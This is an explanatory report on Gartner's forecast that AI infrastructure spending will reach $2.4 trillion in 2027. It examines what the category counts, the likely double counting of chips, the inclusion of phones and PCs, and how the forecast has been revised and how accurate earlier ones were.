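# Gartner's forecast that AI infrastructure spending will pass $2 trillion in 2027

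## What does the forecast say, and who made it?

In November 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world will spend $2.4 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 53% more than in 2026. AI infrastructure is Gartner's term for the equipment and rented computing power that AI runs on. Servers built for AI are the largest item, and the category also includes networking gear, processing chips and devices such as AI PCs and phones. Gartner expects infrastructure to make up 59% of all spending on AI in 2027. EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that Gartner expects infrastructure spending to rise from $1.563 trillion to $2.397 trillion and total AI spending to reach $4.05 trillion.

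Gartner published the forecast about seven weeks before the end of 2026, so its $1.563 trillion figure for that year is also partly a prediction, and the 53% increase is the change from one estimate to another.

### Gartner and its clients

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, sells research and advice about business and technology. It employs more than 2,500 experts, and its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Its clients are senior executives, many of whom buy technology for their organizations, and technology vendors. A chief information officer might use a spending forecast to plan next year's budget, or to judge whether a supplier's price increase is out of line with the market. A server maker might use the same forecast to decide how many parts to order.

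Gartner released the forecast around the time of its IT Symposium/Xpo conference in Barcelona, according to *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026), an article on the trade news site ITPro. The public release covers 2026 and 2027. It is based on a longer report that only clients can read, *Forecast: AI Spending, Worldwide, 2025-2030, 3Q26* ("3Q26" means the third quarter of 2026). In the release, Gartner does not explain its method or say how many servers it expects companies to buy or at what price. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and compare the totals with other forecasts, but they cannot rebuild the estimate from its parts.

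Gartner's clients include technology providers, and a forecast of fast growth is good publicity for anyone selling AI equipment, which is a reason for some caution. It doesn't prove that the forecast is biased, though, because a month earlier Gartner (2026) had published a warning that few sellers would have welcomed. Gartner said that if AI providers keep investing at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. Impairment is an accounting write-down, which a company makes when an asset will earn less than its recorded value.

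### The nine markets

Gartner divides AI spending into nine markets. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted the whole table in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), and the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение published the same figures in *Gartner* (2026). The amounts below are in billions of US dollars. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Market | 2026 | 2027 | Increase | Growth |
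|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,563 | 2,397 | 834 | 53% |
| *of which AI-optimized servers* | *527.6* | *957.2* | *429.6* | *81%* |
| AI services | 576 | 746 | 170 | 30% |
| AI software | 458 | 649 | 191 | 42% |
| AI cybersecurity | 51 | 86 | 35 | 69% |
| AI agents and assistants | 30 | 67 | 37 | 123% |
| Generative AI models | 28 | 51 | 23 | 82% |
| AI platforms for data science and machine learning | 26 | 35 | 9 | 35% |
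| AI application development platforms | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20% |
| AI data | 3 | 6 | 3 | 100% |
| **Total** | **2,746** | **4,050** | **1,304** | **47.5%** |

(The nine markets add up to $1 billion less than the total in each year, because of rounding.)

Infrastructure accounts for $834 billion of the $1,304 billion increase in AI spending, or about 64%. Servers alone add $429.6 billion, which is about half of the infrastructure increase and a third of the total increase.

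Spending on the rest of infrastructure grows much more slowly than spending on servers, rising 39% from about $1,035 billion in 2026 to $1,440 billion in 2027. AI spending outside infrastructure grows by 40%. Servers therefore account for the entire increase in infrastructure's share of the total, from 57% to 59%, and the infrastructure forecast depends heavily on whether the server figure is right.

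Some of the smaller markets grow faster than servers in percentage terms. Shepherd picked out agents and assistants, up 123%, along with generative AI models and cybersecurity. But the six smallest markets together add only $109 billion, about a quarter of what servers add, and make up only 6% of AI spending in 2027.

AI services, the second-largest market, covers consultants and other suppliers paid to work on a client's AI strategy, prepare its data, connect AI to its existing systems and keep it running. Gartner says software spending is growing because vendors are adding AI features to products they already sell and organizations are investing in new platforms to manage and govern their use of AI. Some of the $649 billion is therefore likely to be spent on existing programs that now include AI.

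Gartner expects spending on generative AI models, the systems that produce text, images or code, to reach $51 billion in 2027. About $41 billion of that, or 81%, would go to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. Spending on models for a particular industry or task would nearly double from about $5 billion. The forecast includes $47 of infrastructure spending for every $1 spent on models. That comparison understates AI's income, because customers also pay for AI through software, agents and rented computing, which Gartner counts in other categories.

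### What an AI server does, and who buys it

An AI-optimized server is a computer built around accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), but some large companies also design their own. Running a language model consists mostly of simple multiplications. An accelerator performs many thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor is flexible but handles relatively few calculations at a time. A typical server holds eight accelerators, but in some newer designs dozens share a rack and work almost as one machine.

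The server also needs storage drives, fast links to other servers, ordinary processors to direct the work, and a lot of memory. A model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and an accelerator sits idle when those numbers reach it too slowly. Builders therefore put expensive, very fast memory right beside the accelerators, which makes the price of an AI server depend heavily on the price of memory.

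Companies use these machines for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model. Developers have the model attempt a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, then adjust its numbers slightly so that it does better, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A large training run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, when its numbers stay fixed and the accelerators calculate a response to each request. Every question to a chatbot and every step an AI agent takes requires inference. Training costs depend on how many models developers build and how large they are, while inference costs rise with use and continue as long as people use the model.

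In August, Gartner (2026) drew this contrast between "continuous, real-time execution" and "periodic training". It expected customers renting computing power designed for AI from cloud companies to spend $23.3 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in 2026. Inference's share of that spending would rise from 55% in 2026 to 59% in 2027. The 2026 total, about $42 billion, is less than 3% of all AI infrastructure spending that year, so it is weak evidence of how work is divided between inference and training inside the companies that own most of the servers.

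Those owners include the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They run their own AI products on the servers and rent out computing power to others. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators. Gartner says server spending is growing partly because both groups continue to build.

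When a hyperscaler buys servers, the cost counts as capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. The company pays at the start but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. A start-up that rents the same servers has a running cost instead, like office rent.

A fairly small number of buyers can therefore change the forecast substantially. In an earlier edition, from September 2025, Gartner (2025) said its figures assumed that the major hyperscalers would keep increasing their investment, with Chinese companies and new AI cloud providers joining in. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) still described AI spending as dominated by technology vendors and hyperscalers, and thought that other businesses had yet to use their spending power. The $2.4 trillion is thus mostly a forecast of what technology companies will spend, and a much weaker guide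 to demand for AI at the average bank or hospital.

### More servers, or dearer ones?

In Shepherd's headline, infrastructure spending is set to "top $2 trillion", which is correct but imprecise. The article's first sentence gives the full figure, $2.4 trillion. The headline omits almost $400 billion, nearly as much as Gartner expects server spending to grow in the year. The subheading gives the cause: "Rising memory prices and inference demand will push AI server costs up".

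Gartner discusses those two causes separately. John-David Lovelock, its chief of research, attributed the growth in infrastructure spending to the amount of work the equipment has to do. He said that users are scaling up inference faster than Gartner had anticipated and that training needs more and more computing. Both are reasons to buy more equipment. Gartner brings up prices only when it discusses servers, where it cites both building by hyperscalers and neoclouds and "memflation". That is its word for the sharp rise in memory prices and the effect on hardware prices, which makes servers more expensive but no more powerful.

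The subheading combines the two and omits training, although Shepherd quotes Lovelock's whole sentence further down. If "costs" means total spending on servers, the subheading is a fair summary with one cause missing. A reader could just as easily take it to mean the price of each server and conclude that inference makes servers more expensive. Heavy demand can raise the price of scarce parts, but Gartner does not make that argument in its release. *Global AI spending to hit $4 trillion in 2027 as infrastructure outlay* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, stays closer to the original and lists investment by cloud companies alongside memory-related costs.

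Because the forecast is in dollars, the 81% rise in server spending reflects both how many servers companies buy and how much they pay for them. Companies could be buying about 51% more servers if the average price of a comparable server rises by 20%, but only about 21% more if it rises by 50%. These price rises are illustrations; Gartner does not say in the release how much of the 81% comes from memflation.

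In September, Lovelock described demand for AI infrastructure as "inelastic" to memory-related price increases (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*). This means that higher prices do little to reduce the amount that companies buy. If servers become 20% more expensive and companies still buy almost as many, their total spending rises by almost 20%. If buyers had been more sensitive to price, they would have cut their orders, and higher memory prices could have left total spending unchanged or even lowered it.

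In Lovelock's view, then, higher memory prices raise the forecast instead of lowering it. But he was describing demand in September 2026. Spending would reach $957.2 billion only if buyers stayed just as willing to buy through the end of 2027, while paying server prices that Gartner expects to keep rising.

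## What does the $2.4 trillion count?

In October 2026, three weeks before its AI forecast, Gartner published a forecast of worldwide IT spending. One of its categories is data center systems, which covers servers, storage and networking equipment, whether or not they are used for AI. Gartner expects spending on data center systems to be $1.366 trillion in 2027. Its figure for AI infrastructure in the same year is $1 trillion higher, which is odd if AI infrastructure is only the part of a data center that runs AI.

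Gibson (2026) reprinted the October table in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*. The amounts are in billions of US dollars, and the largest category in 2027 comes first.

| Category | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1,464 | 1,679 | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Services | 1,557 | 1,633 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Communications services | 1,352 | 1,391 | 4.1% | 2.9% |
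| Data center systems | 879 | 1,366 | 73.8% | 55.5% |
| Devices | 847 | 916 | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | 292 | 367 | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| **All IT spending** | **6,391** | **7,352** | **14.5%** | **15.0%** |

The mismatch comes from the definition of AI infrastructure, which is broader than the name suggests.

### Five kinds of product

In May 2026 Gartner said the category includes AI-optimized servers, rented AI computing, AI networking, AI processing chips, and devices. Gibson quoted the same list from Gartner in September.

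Gartner calls rented AI computing "AI-optimized IaaS". IaaS stands for infrastructure as a service, which is computing power that customers rent from a cloud company. Gartner (2025) limits the AI-optimized category to accelerators and other high-performance equipment designed for large-scale AI work. AI networking, which Gartner calls "AI network fabric", is a dedicated network that links clusters of GPUs. AI processing chips are the accelerators and similar chips that semiconductor companies sell. Devices are mainly PCs and phones with AI features.

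Only two of these, servers and networking, also fall under data center systems. Rented computing and devices have their own rows in the October table, and chips have no row. The data center systems category also includes ordinary servers and storage that Gartner does not list under AI infrastructure.

Gartner's 2027 totals for AI infrastructure and data center systems both include $957 billion of AI-optimized servers. The rest of AI infrastructure comes to $1,440 billion, and the rest of data center systems to $409 billion. The gap of about $1 trillion consists of the chips, phones, PCs and rented computing in AI infrastructure, minus the ordinary servers and storage in data center systems.

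### Phones and PCs

Gartner no longer publishes the size of each part. Its last public table with separate lines, from September 2025, has the following figures in billions of dollars. The totals and shares are calculated from the five lines.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers | 140.1 | 267.5 | 329.5 | 28% |
| Rented AI computing | 7.4 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 3% |
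| AI processing chips | 138.8 | 209.2 | 267.9 | 23% |
| AI PCs | 51.0 | 90.4 | 144.4 | 12% |
| Generative-AI smartphones | 244.7 | 298.2 | 393.3 | 34% |
| **Total of the five lines** | **582.1** | **883.7** | **1,172.7** | **100%** |

Smartphones were the largest line in all three years. Phones and PCs together made up about 46% of the 2026 total, well ahead of servers. The table has no line for AI networking, so it doesn't match the current category exactly.

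Gartner must be counting the whole price of each AI phone or laptop, because the total is too large to cover only their AI features. AI PCs and generative-AI smartphones came to $389 billion in 2025, about half of what Gartner now estimates the world spent on all devices that year.

Few people buy the devices for those features, either. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) expected devices with AI built in to make up almost the whole consumer market by 2028, but Lovelock said that "consumers are not chasing these features". Manufacturers include them as standard. Gartner (2024) likewise predicted that by the end of 2026 every PC businesses buy would be an AI PC, which it defined as one with a neural processing unit, a processor for AI tasks. A firm that replaces a worn-out laptop with the current model therefore adds to AI infrastructure spending, even if nobody ever runs an AI program on it.

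This also affects growth rates. In September 2025 Gartner expected spending to rise 60% in 2026 on AI PCs and 32% on generative-AI smartphones. Its October 2026 table has spending on all devices rising only 7.2% that year. Most of the growth in AI devices must therefore come from devices with AI replacing older ones, with little extra money going into devices overall. The trade publication The Next Platform made this point about the whole forecast in *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending*: Gartner moves products into the AI total as they gain AI functions, however minor.

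That article also reported that by early 2026 Gartner had replaced its detailed table with a single line for all AI infrastructure, so readers could no longer separate data center spending from spending on PCs and phones.

### What the mix could be in 2027

The 2027 breakdown is not public, but it will differ from the one in the September 2025 table. Gartner has since raised its 2026 forecast for AI-optimized servers from $329.5 billion to $527.6 billion, and it expects $957.2 billion in 2027. These servers would then make up 40% of the category, compared with 28% of the total for the five lines in the older forecast.

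We can use Gartner's other forecasts to set some limits on the rest. In August, Gartner predicted $66.1 billion of spending on rented AI computing in 2027. Subtracting servers and rented computing from $2,397 billion leaves about $1,374 billion for devices, chips and networking. Spending on AI devices can hardly exceed spending on all devices, which is $916 billion in the October table. Devices would therefore be at most about 38% of the category, and chips and networking together would be at least $458 billion.

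This calculation mixes forecasts from August, October and November, and it assumes that Gartner values devices the same way in each. It still shows that the 46% share for phones and PCs is out of date. The true share could be well below 38%, a figure that assumes every phone, tablet and PC sold in 2027 counts as an AI device.

Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast puts the chatbot era on a 2027* (2026) includes figures from the July edition of Gartner's more detailed client report, which runs to 2030. For 2030, Gartner expected $2.79 trillion of AI infrastructure spending, including $981.7 billion on servers, $904.4 billion on devices and $656.4 billion on chips. Consumers would buy $647.4 billion of the devices. Devices would make up 32% of the category, nearly as much as servers. Gartner has since raised its server forecast, so devices probably have a smaller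 share in the November edition.

### Counting the same chip twice

In a made-up example, a chip company sells eight accelerators to a server maker for $240,000. The server maker builds them into a machine and sells it for $400,000 to a cloud company, which rents it out for $150,000 in the first year. The three companies' sales total $790,000, but the cloud company spent only $400,000 on the equipment, including the chips.

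Gartner's AI infrastructure category has a line for each of these sales. If Gartner simply adds the lines together, it counts the chips twice, and it counts both the purchase of the server and the rent that helps pay for it.

In *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner's AI Spending Forecast* (2025), The Next Platform asked Lovelock about the chip line. "This is a spending forecast, not a value-add projection," he replied. He explained that the forecast includes both the money semiconductor companies make in a year and the money server companies make. A value-added measure would subtract what each company paid its suppliers. By that measure, the server maker in the example would add $160,000, and the chips and server together would total $400,000.

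A server maker's revenue includes the price of the chips in its servers, so adding the chip makers' revenue counts those chips twice. The article concluded instead that the chip and server figures could not overlap, because Gartner adds the lines together to get a total. Lovelock's answer doesn't support that conclusion.

Gartner's July 2026 client report gives better evidence. According to Software Strategies Blog, it describes the forecast as covering the whole AI value chain, so both a chip and the server containing it count. The blog is a secondhand source, but its account fits what Lovelock said, and nothing in the November release suggests that Gartner has changed its approach. The overlap between chips and servers is therefore probably real.

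The size of the overlap can change the total substantially. The Next Platform added the servers, rented computing and chips in the September 2025 table and got $635 billion of AI data center hardware for 2026. Without the chip line, the sum is $367 billion.

The chip line for 2027 is not public, but the available figures put it above $320 billion, or about 13% of the $2.4 trillion. Chips and networking come to at least $458 billion by the calculation above. Software Strategies Blog's *AI infrastructure spending forecasts compared* (2026) and other posts on the same page use Gartner's client data to split data center systems into $1.19 trillion of servers, $42.3 billion of external storage and, by subtraction, about $134 billion of networking equipment. Subtracting all of that networking from the $458 billion gives the minimum for chips. The chip line is larger if some of the networking is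 not for AI, or if AI devices account for less than the maximum.

Gartner may count some chips only once. A large cloud company can buy accelerators directly from the chip designer and pay a manufacturer only to assemble the servers. The manufacturer's revenue might then exclude the chips, so Gartner would record them only in the chip line. Other chips could overlap with a different line. In its 2024 forecast of AI chip revenue, Gartner attributed 47% of the market to computer electronics, a group that included PCs, and much less to accelerators in servers. If the current chip line still covers PC chips, Gartner counts those once as chips and again as part of the PC. The percentages in that forecast are not a safe guide to the present category, though, because the forecast is old and its total for 2024 was only $71 billion, about half of what Gartner reported for that year in September 2025.

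The overlap between servers and rented computing is an inference. Lovelock told The Next Platform that the rental line represents what hyperscalers earn from selling AI computing. Gartner separately counts the servers they buy, and its published definitions do not mention subtracting those used for rentals. This overlap is also less exact than counting the same chip twice, because rent in 2027 partly pays for servers from earlier years and also covers electricity, buildings, staff and profit.

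All rented AI computing comes to only $66.1 billion in 2027, less than 3% of the category. The Next Platform had expected a much higher figure because AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent so much computing from the big cloud companies. Lovelock said the figure is low because the cloud companies use much of their capacity for their own products. Gartner does not try to track this internal use. When Microsoft runs its Copilot assistant on its own servers, for example, Gartner records the income under email and office software.

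Gartner's IT spending forecast does not count chips twice, because none of its six categories is for chips. It counts an accelerator only as part of the machine that someone buys. Total AI spending of $4.05 trillion is 55% of the $7.35 trillion that Gartner expects for all IT in 2027, but the AI total includes chip sales that the IT total does not count separately. The Next Platform calculated a share of 41.5% for 2026 in the same way. If the AI totals count chips twice, AI's true share is lower in both years.

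### Land, buildings and power

A data center also needs a site, a building, a connection to the power grid, backup generators and cooling. None of these is on Gartner's list, so AI infrastructure spending excludes a large part of the cost of putting the servers to work. Software Strategies Blog notes that the "data center systems" category also excludes buildings and power. Analysts usually treat these as separate markets. ComSoc Techblog, for example, distinguishes power and cooling equipment from construction, real estate and IT equipment. AI infrastructure spending also excludes electricity bills and the wages of data center staff, which are running costs.

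The $2.4 trillion is a market forecast, which adds up what sellers earn. Gibson reports that Gartner bases its IT forecast on the sales of more than 1,000 vendors. The figure does not measure capital spending, which is what a buyer pays and includes the land and the building.

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a new data center: $6 billion on AI servers, $1 billion on AI networking, and $3 billion on land, construction, power and cooling. The company reports capital spending of $10 billion. If the accelerators in the servers cost the server maker $4 billion, a forecast built like Gartner's would record $11 billion, because it would count the servers, the networking and the accelerators again, but not the site. The two totals are close only because counting the accelerators twice adds $4 billion, while leaving out the site removes $3 billion.

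Other differences do not cancel out. A family that buys a phone, or a start-up that rents accelerators, adds to Gartner's figure but not to capital spending. A technology company's capital budget, meanwhile, can include assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Subtracting the hyperscalers' planned capital spending from $2.4 trillion would therefore not show how much everyone else plans to spend on AI.

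### How much is data center equipment?

The most useful number for questions about computing power is spending on AI equipment in data centers, excluding phones and laptops and counting each chip only once. Gartner doesn't publish that number, but its forecasts are enough to estimate a rough range for 2027.

The lower bound is the $957 billion for AI-optimized servers, which includes the accelerators and memory inside them but omits the networking and storage they need.

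The $1,366 billion for all data center systems is an approximate ceiling. It covers storage and networking, but also ordinary servers that run websites or payroll systems, so the AI portion should be smaller.

The blog's figure of $1.19 trillion for all servers lowers the ceiling further. If $957 billion of that is for AI-optimized servers, about $233 billion is for ordinary servers. Subtracting that from data center systems leaves about $1,133 billion for AI servers and all storage and networking. This is still likely too high, because some of the storage and networking isn't for AI.

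The same steps work for 2026, when Gartner expects $722.4 billion of spending on all servers. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Measure | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers only | 528 | 957 | 81% |
| AI-optimized servers plus all storage and networking | 684 | 1,133 | 66% |
| All data center systems | 879 | 1,366 | 55% |
| AI infrastructure, as Gartner defines it | 1,563 | 2,397 | 53% |

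The range depends on Gartner defining "server" the same way and using the same prices in both forecasts. According to the blog, the client data for the IT forecast does not separate AI servers from others, so nobody outside Gartner can check this directly. The result is at least plausible, because it implies that spending on ordinary servers would rise roughly 20%, from about $195 billion in 2026 to $233 billion in 2027, a year when Gartner expects memory to keep pushing up hardware prices.

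A forecast from IDC, a rival research firm, also gives some support for the floor. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts $497 billion of AI infrastructure spending for 2026. IDC uses a much narrower definition than Gartner. It covers only servers and storage that run AI work, according to Software Strategies Blog, and servers make up nearly all of the spending. Gartner's figure for AI-optimized servers in 2026 is about 6% higher than IDC's total.

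The upper limit is less certain because some equipment might not be counted under data center systems. Gartner expects that by 2028, more than 80% of hyperscalers will use AI networking equipment that they build themselves or order from contract manufacturers. If Gartner's networking figures leave out some of that equipment, or its server figures leave out chips that hyperscalers buy directly, the true total would be higher.

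With those reservations, AI equipment for data centers probably accounts for $957 billion to $1,133 billion of spending in 2027, or 40% to 47% of Gartner's $2.4 trillion. The looser upper limit of $1,366 billion is 57%. Spending on data center equipment grows faster than the 53% headline rate on all three measures, because the headline figure includes slower-growing products.

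## How has the forecast changed, and how accurate were earlier ones?

In January 2026, Gartner (2026) expected AI infrastructure spending to reach $1.748 trillion in 2027. By November it had raised that forecast by $649 billion, most of it after May. The table shows the public forecasts from 2026, in billions of dollars. The September figure comes from Waters (2026) in the education technology magazine *THE Journal*.

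| Published | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1,366 | 1,748 | 28% |
| May 2026 | 1,432 | 1,890 | 32% |
| September 2026 | 1,484 | – | – |
| November 2026 | 1,563 | 2,397 | 53% |

Gartner raised its forecast in every update, and the last increase to the 2026 figure was the largest. It added $65 billion in May, $53 billion in September and $79 billion in November, when more than ten months of the year were over. Such a large change so late in the year suggests that spending was well above the September forecast, or that Gartner had corrected its estimates for earlier in the year.

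### Where the extra $507 billion came from

Gartner raised its forecast for 2027 by 27% between May and November. It increased its estimate for 2026 by 9%, so growth in 2027 starts from a higher base, and it raised the expected growth rate from 32% to 53%, which adds another 16%. Together, these changes account for the 27% rise, since 1.09 × 1.16 is about 1.27.

If Gartner had changed only the 2026 figure, its forecast for 2027 would have been about $2,064 billion, which is $174 billion more than in May. The other $333 billion comes from faster growth. (Making the two changes in the opposite order gives $202 billion and $305 billion, because each one enlarges the effect of the other.)

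The higher base for 2026 is better supported than the faster growth forecast for 2027, because many vendors had already reported their sales for much of 2026. The faster growth accounts for 60% to 66% of the increase and is a judgment about a year that has not begun. The revision from January to May was less speculative in this respect, because more than half of it came from a higher figure for 2026.

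Servers probably explain much of the faster growth. In July, Gartner forecast that spending on AI-optimized servers would reach $981.7 billion in 2030. In November, it forecast almost as much, $957.2 billion, for 2027. If spending grew at a steady rate from $528 billion in 2026 to the July figure for 2030, it would be only about $616 billion in 2027. The July forecast for 2027 may have been higher, since growth often slows over time, but Gartner must have raised its server forecast a great deal in four months. In the November release, Gartner does not mention any change in what counts as an AI-optimized server.

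Coverage of Gartner's October IT spending forecast gives a third reason for the faster growth, besides inference demand and memory prices. According to *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元，AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, Gartner raised its long-term outlook for data center systems because it now sees AI infrastructure partly as an investment asset. It expects hyperscalers, private investors and technology companies to keep investing. Such forecasts depend partly on investors' confidence, which can change faster than how much computing people use.

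### The forecasts outside infrastructure

Gartner hardly changed its forecast for the rest of AI spending. The table compares Gartner's 2027 figures from May with those that IT之家 reprinted in November, in billions of dollars.

| Market | May | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,890 | 2,397 | +27% |
| AI services | 759 | 746 | −2% |
| AI software | 638 | 649 | +2% |
| AI cybersecurity | 86 | 86 | 0% |
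| AI agents and assistants | – | 67 | new |
| Generative AI models | 59 | 51 | −14% |
| AI platforms for data science and machine learning | 43 | 35 | −18% |
| AI application development platforms | 11 | 12 | +10% |
| AI data | 6 | 6 | about 0% |
| **Total** | **3,493** | **4,050** | **+16%** |

Between May and November, Gartner raised its forecast for total AI spending in 2027, and infrastructure accounts for 91% of the increase. The forecast for everything else rose by about $50 billion, or 3%, but would have fallen by about $18 billion without the new category for agents and assistants. In May, Gartner expected $1.18 of spending on AI infrastructure in 2027 for every $1 spent on other AI products and services, and in November it expected $1.45.

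Gartner cut its forecasts for spending on generative AI models because it lowered its estimate of 2025 spending, not because it had become more pessimistic about demand. In May it put 2025 spending at $15.5 billion. In July, Gartner (2026) put it at $13.0 billion, 16% less, and did not explain the difference. Over the same period it raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 110% to 117% and kept its growth forecast for 2027 at about 82%. Because the starting point was lower, forecast spending for 2026 still fell from $32.6 billion to $28.3 billion, and the 2027 figure fell with it.

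This makes growth rates a poor guide to Gartner's revisions. In September, Gibson reported Gartner's statement that the growth rate for models had risen, and a reader would reasonably assume that the dollar forecast had risen too.

The missing model spending does not appear to have moved to the new line for agents and assistants. The lower figures for models were already in the July release, two months before Gartner announced the new line. Gibson reports that, for that line, Gartner took cross-functional agents, which work across several parts of a business, out of AI software and then added agents and assistants for consumers. Gartner did not say that it had moved anything out of models.

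The line does make software spending harder to compare between the two forecasts. Software and agents together come to $716 billion in the November forecast, 12% more than software alone in May. Some of that increase is consumer spending that Gartner had not counted before, but it has not said how much.

The small cut to services reflects a shift toward smaller projects. Lovelock said in September that businesses were hiring service providers less often to manage large transformations and more often for work such as using AI features in software they already have.

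### How close were the forecasts for 2026?

In October 2025, Gartner (2025) expected spending on data center systems to grow 19% in 2026, to $582 billion. By July 2026 the forecast was $822 billion, according to IANS's *AI investments to drive global IT spending to $6.37 trillion* (2026). In October 2026 Gartner raised it again, to $879 billion, 73.8% more than in 2025. The expected increase for 2026 had quadrupled in a year, from $93 billion to $373 billion.

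The forecast for all IT spending moved much less. Gartner (2026) put it at $6.15 trillion in February, when Lovelock said that AI infrastructure was growing rapidly "despite concerns about an AI bubble". In April, Gartner (2026) raised it to $6.31 trillion, and by October it was $6.39 trillion.

The table compares early forecasts of 2026 with the most recent ones, in billions of dollars. The recent figure for rented AI computing is from *Global AI-optimised IaaS spending to rise 96% in 2026 to $42 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

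| Category | Early forecast | Recent forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers | 330 (September 2025) | 528 (November 2026) | +60% |
| Data center systems | 582 (October 2025) | 879 (October 2026) | +51% |
| AI infrastructure | 1,366 (January 2026) | 1,563 (November 2026) | +14% |
| Rented AI computing | 37.5 (September 2025) | 42.3 (August 2026) | +13% |
| Generative AI models | 26 (September 2025) | 28 (November 2026) | +9% |
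| All IT spending | 6,084 (October 2025) | 6,391 (October 2026) | +5% |
| All devices | 836 (October 2025) | 847 (October 2026) | +1% |

Gartner's large errors were in data center equipment, which accounts for nearly all of the $307 billion it added to its IT spending forecast. Its forecast for devices was close. The 14% error for AI infrastructure somewhat overstates Gartner's accuracy, because it made that forecast in January 2026, three or four months later than most of the others. By then it had raised its figure for AI-optimized servers to about 17% of AI spending, or roughly $430 billion. It has since added nearly $100 billion more.

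Part of the error came from prices. According to 凤凰网科技, Gartner said in October 2026 that memory prices had more than doubled in 12 months and that the increase had spread to servers, storage and networking equipment. A forecast that correctly predicted how many servers companies would buy in 2026, but missed the rise in memory prices, would still have been well below the final dollar total.

Forecasts made late in a year were much closer. In September 2025, Gartner forecast 2025 spending on AI-optimized servers at $267.5 billion. The growth rate and share it published in January 2026 imply about $288 billion, around 8% more. In October 2025, it estimated that year's spending on data center systems at $489 billion, and by July 2026 it had raised this to $506 billion, 3% more.

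The November forecast extends about 13 months, to the end of 2027, so the errors on servers and data center systems in 2026 are the best comparison. If Gartner's server forecast for 2027 is wrong by the same factor as its September 2025 forecast for 2026, server spending could be as high as $1.5 trillion or as low as $600 billion. This range only illustrates how large an error can be, because it is based on a single year.

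Gartner has raised its 2026 forecast for AI infrastructure spending three times in a row, but this is weak evidence that it is always too cautious or that spending in 2027 will exceed its forecast. If a forecaster uses all the information available, its revisions should go down about as often as up, so three raises in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. Gartner's other upward revisions add little evidence, because they cover mostly the same servers in the same boom.

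### The telecoms boom

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s shows how forecasts can overshoot even when demand is growing quickly. Phone and network companies spent heavily on fiber-optic cable, and many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in its 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, found from the available data that traffic was doubling roughly once a year.

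Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold in three years if it doubles annually. Companies that planned for the faster rate built far more capacity than they could sell. US telecoms investment peaked around 2000 and then fell steeply. WorldCom, whose internet business had helped spread the claim, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after an accounting scandal.

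Someone who had predicted slower growth in telecoms investment would have been too low for several years, then much too high once investment began to fall. Gartner's low forecasts for 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether its 2027 forecast is too low or too high. The comparison is limited because the 100-day claim was about network use, while Gartner is forecasting companies' spending on equipment. That spending could match the forecast even if companies buy more equipment than they need.

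### Why Gartner's accuracy is hard to measure

Gartner's forecasts are hard to check because nobody can directly observe worldwide AI infrastructure spending. Gartner has to estimate the actual total as well as predict it, and it publishes both figures without a margin of error.

Gartner may base much of its AI forecast on the same vendor sales data as its IT forecast. Outsiders can look up the revenue of any publicly traded vendor, but they can't easily sort it into Gartner's categories, because a company may report a single figure for all its servers and someone has to decide how much of that is for AI. Companies also end their financial years in different months, and many private ones publish no accounts.

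Sales data only cover the past, so Gartner also needs assumptions about orders, prices and its customers' budgets to forecast 2027. If the forecast misses, the public may not be able to tell which assumptions were wrong.

Gartner's changes to its categories also make its estimates harder to compare. In September 2025 it estimated total AI spending for that year at $1.479 trillion. In January 2026 it raised that estimate 19%, to $1.757 trillion. More than half of the increase came from AI services, which went from $283 billion to $439 billion. Between the two releases, Gartner also reorganized its table and added lines such as cybersecurity and data. It did not say in the January release how much of the increase came from new information about 2025 and how much from counting more kinds of spending.

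Gartner's total for 2026 also rose, from $2.023 trillion in its September 2025 forecast to $2.746 trillion in its November 2026 forecast. This 36% increase can't all be counted as forecasting error, because the two totals cover different products. The figure for AI-optimized servers is a fairer test because Gartner has kept that category name throughout, though it could have changed the definition.

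### Checking the forecast in 2028

The best figure for testing the forecast is Gartner's estimate of 2027 AI infrastructure spending in its first forecast based on data from after the end of that year. Gartner published its 2026 forecast of this kind in May, so if it keeps to that schedule, the figure will appear around May 2028. An estimate from January 2028 would be a good early guide, because Gartner's figure for 2025 infrastructure spending rose only 1% between January and May 2026, from $965 billion to $976 billion.

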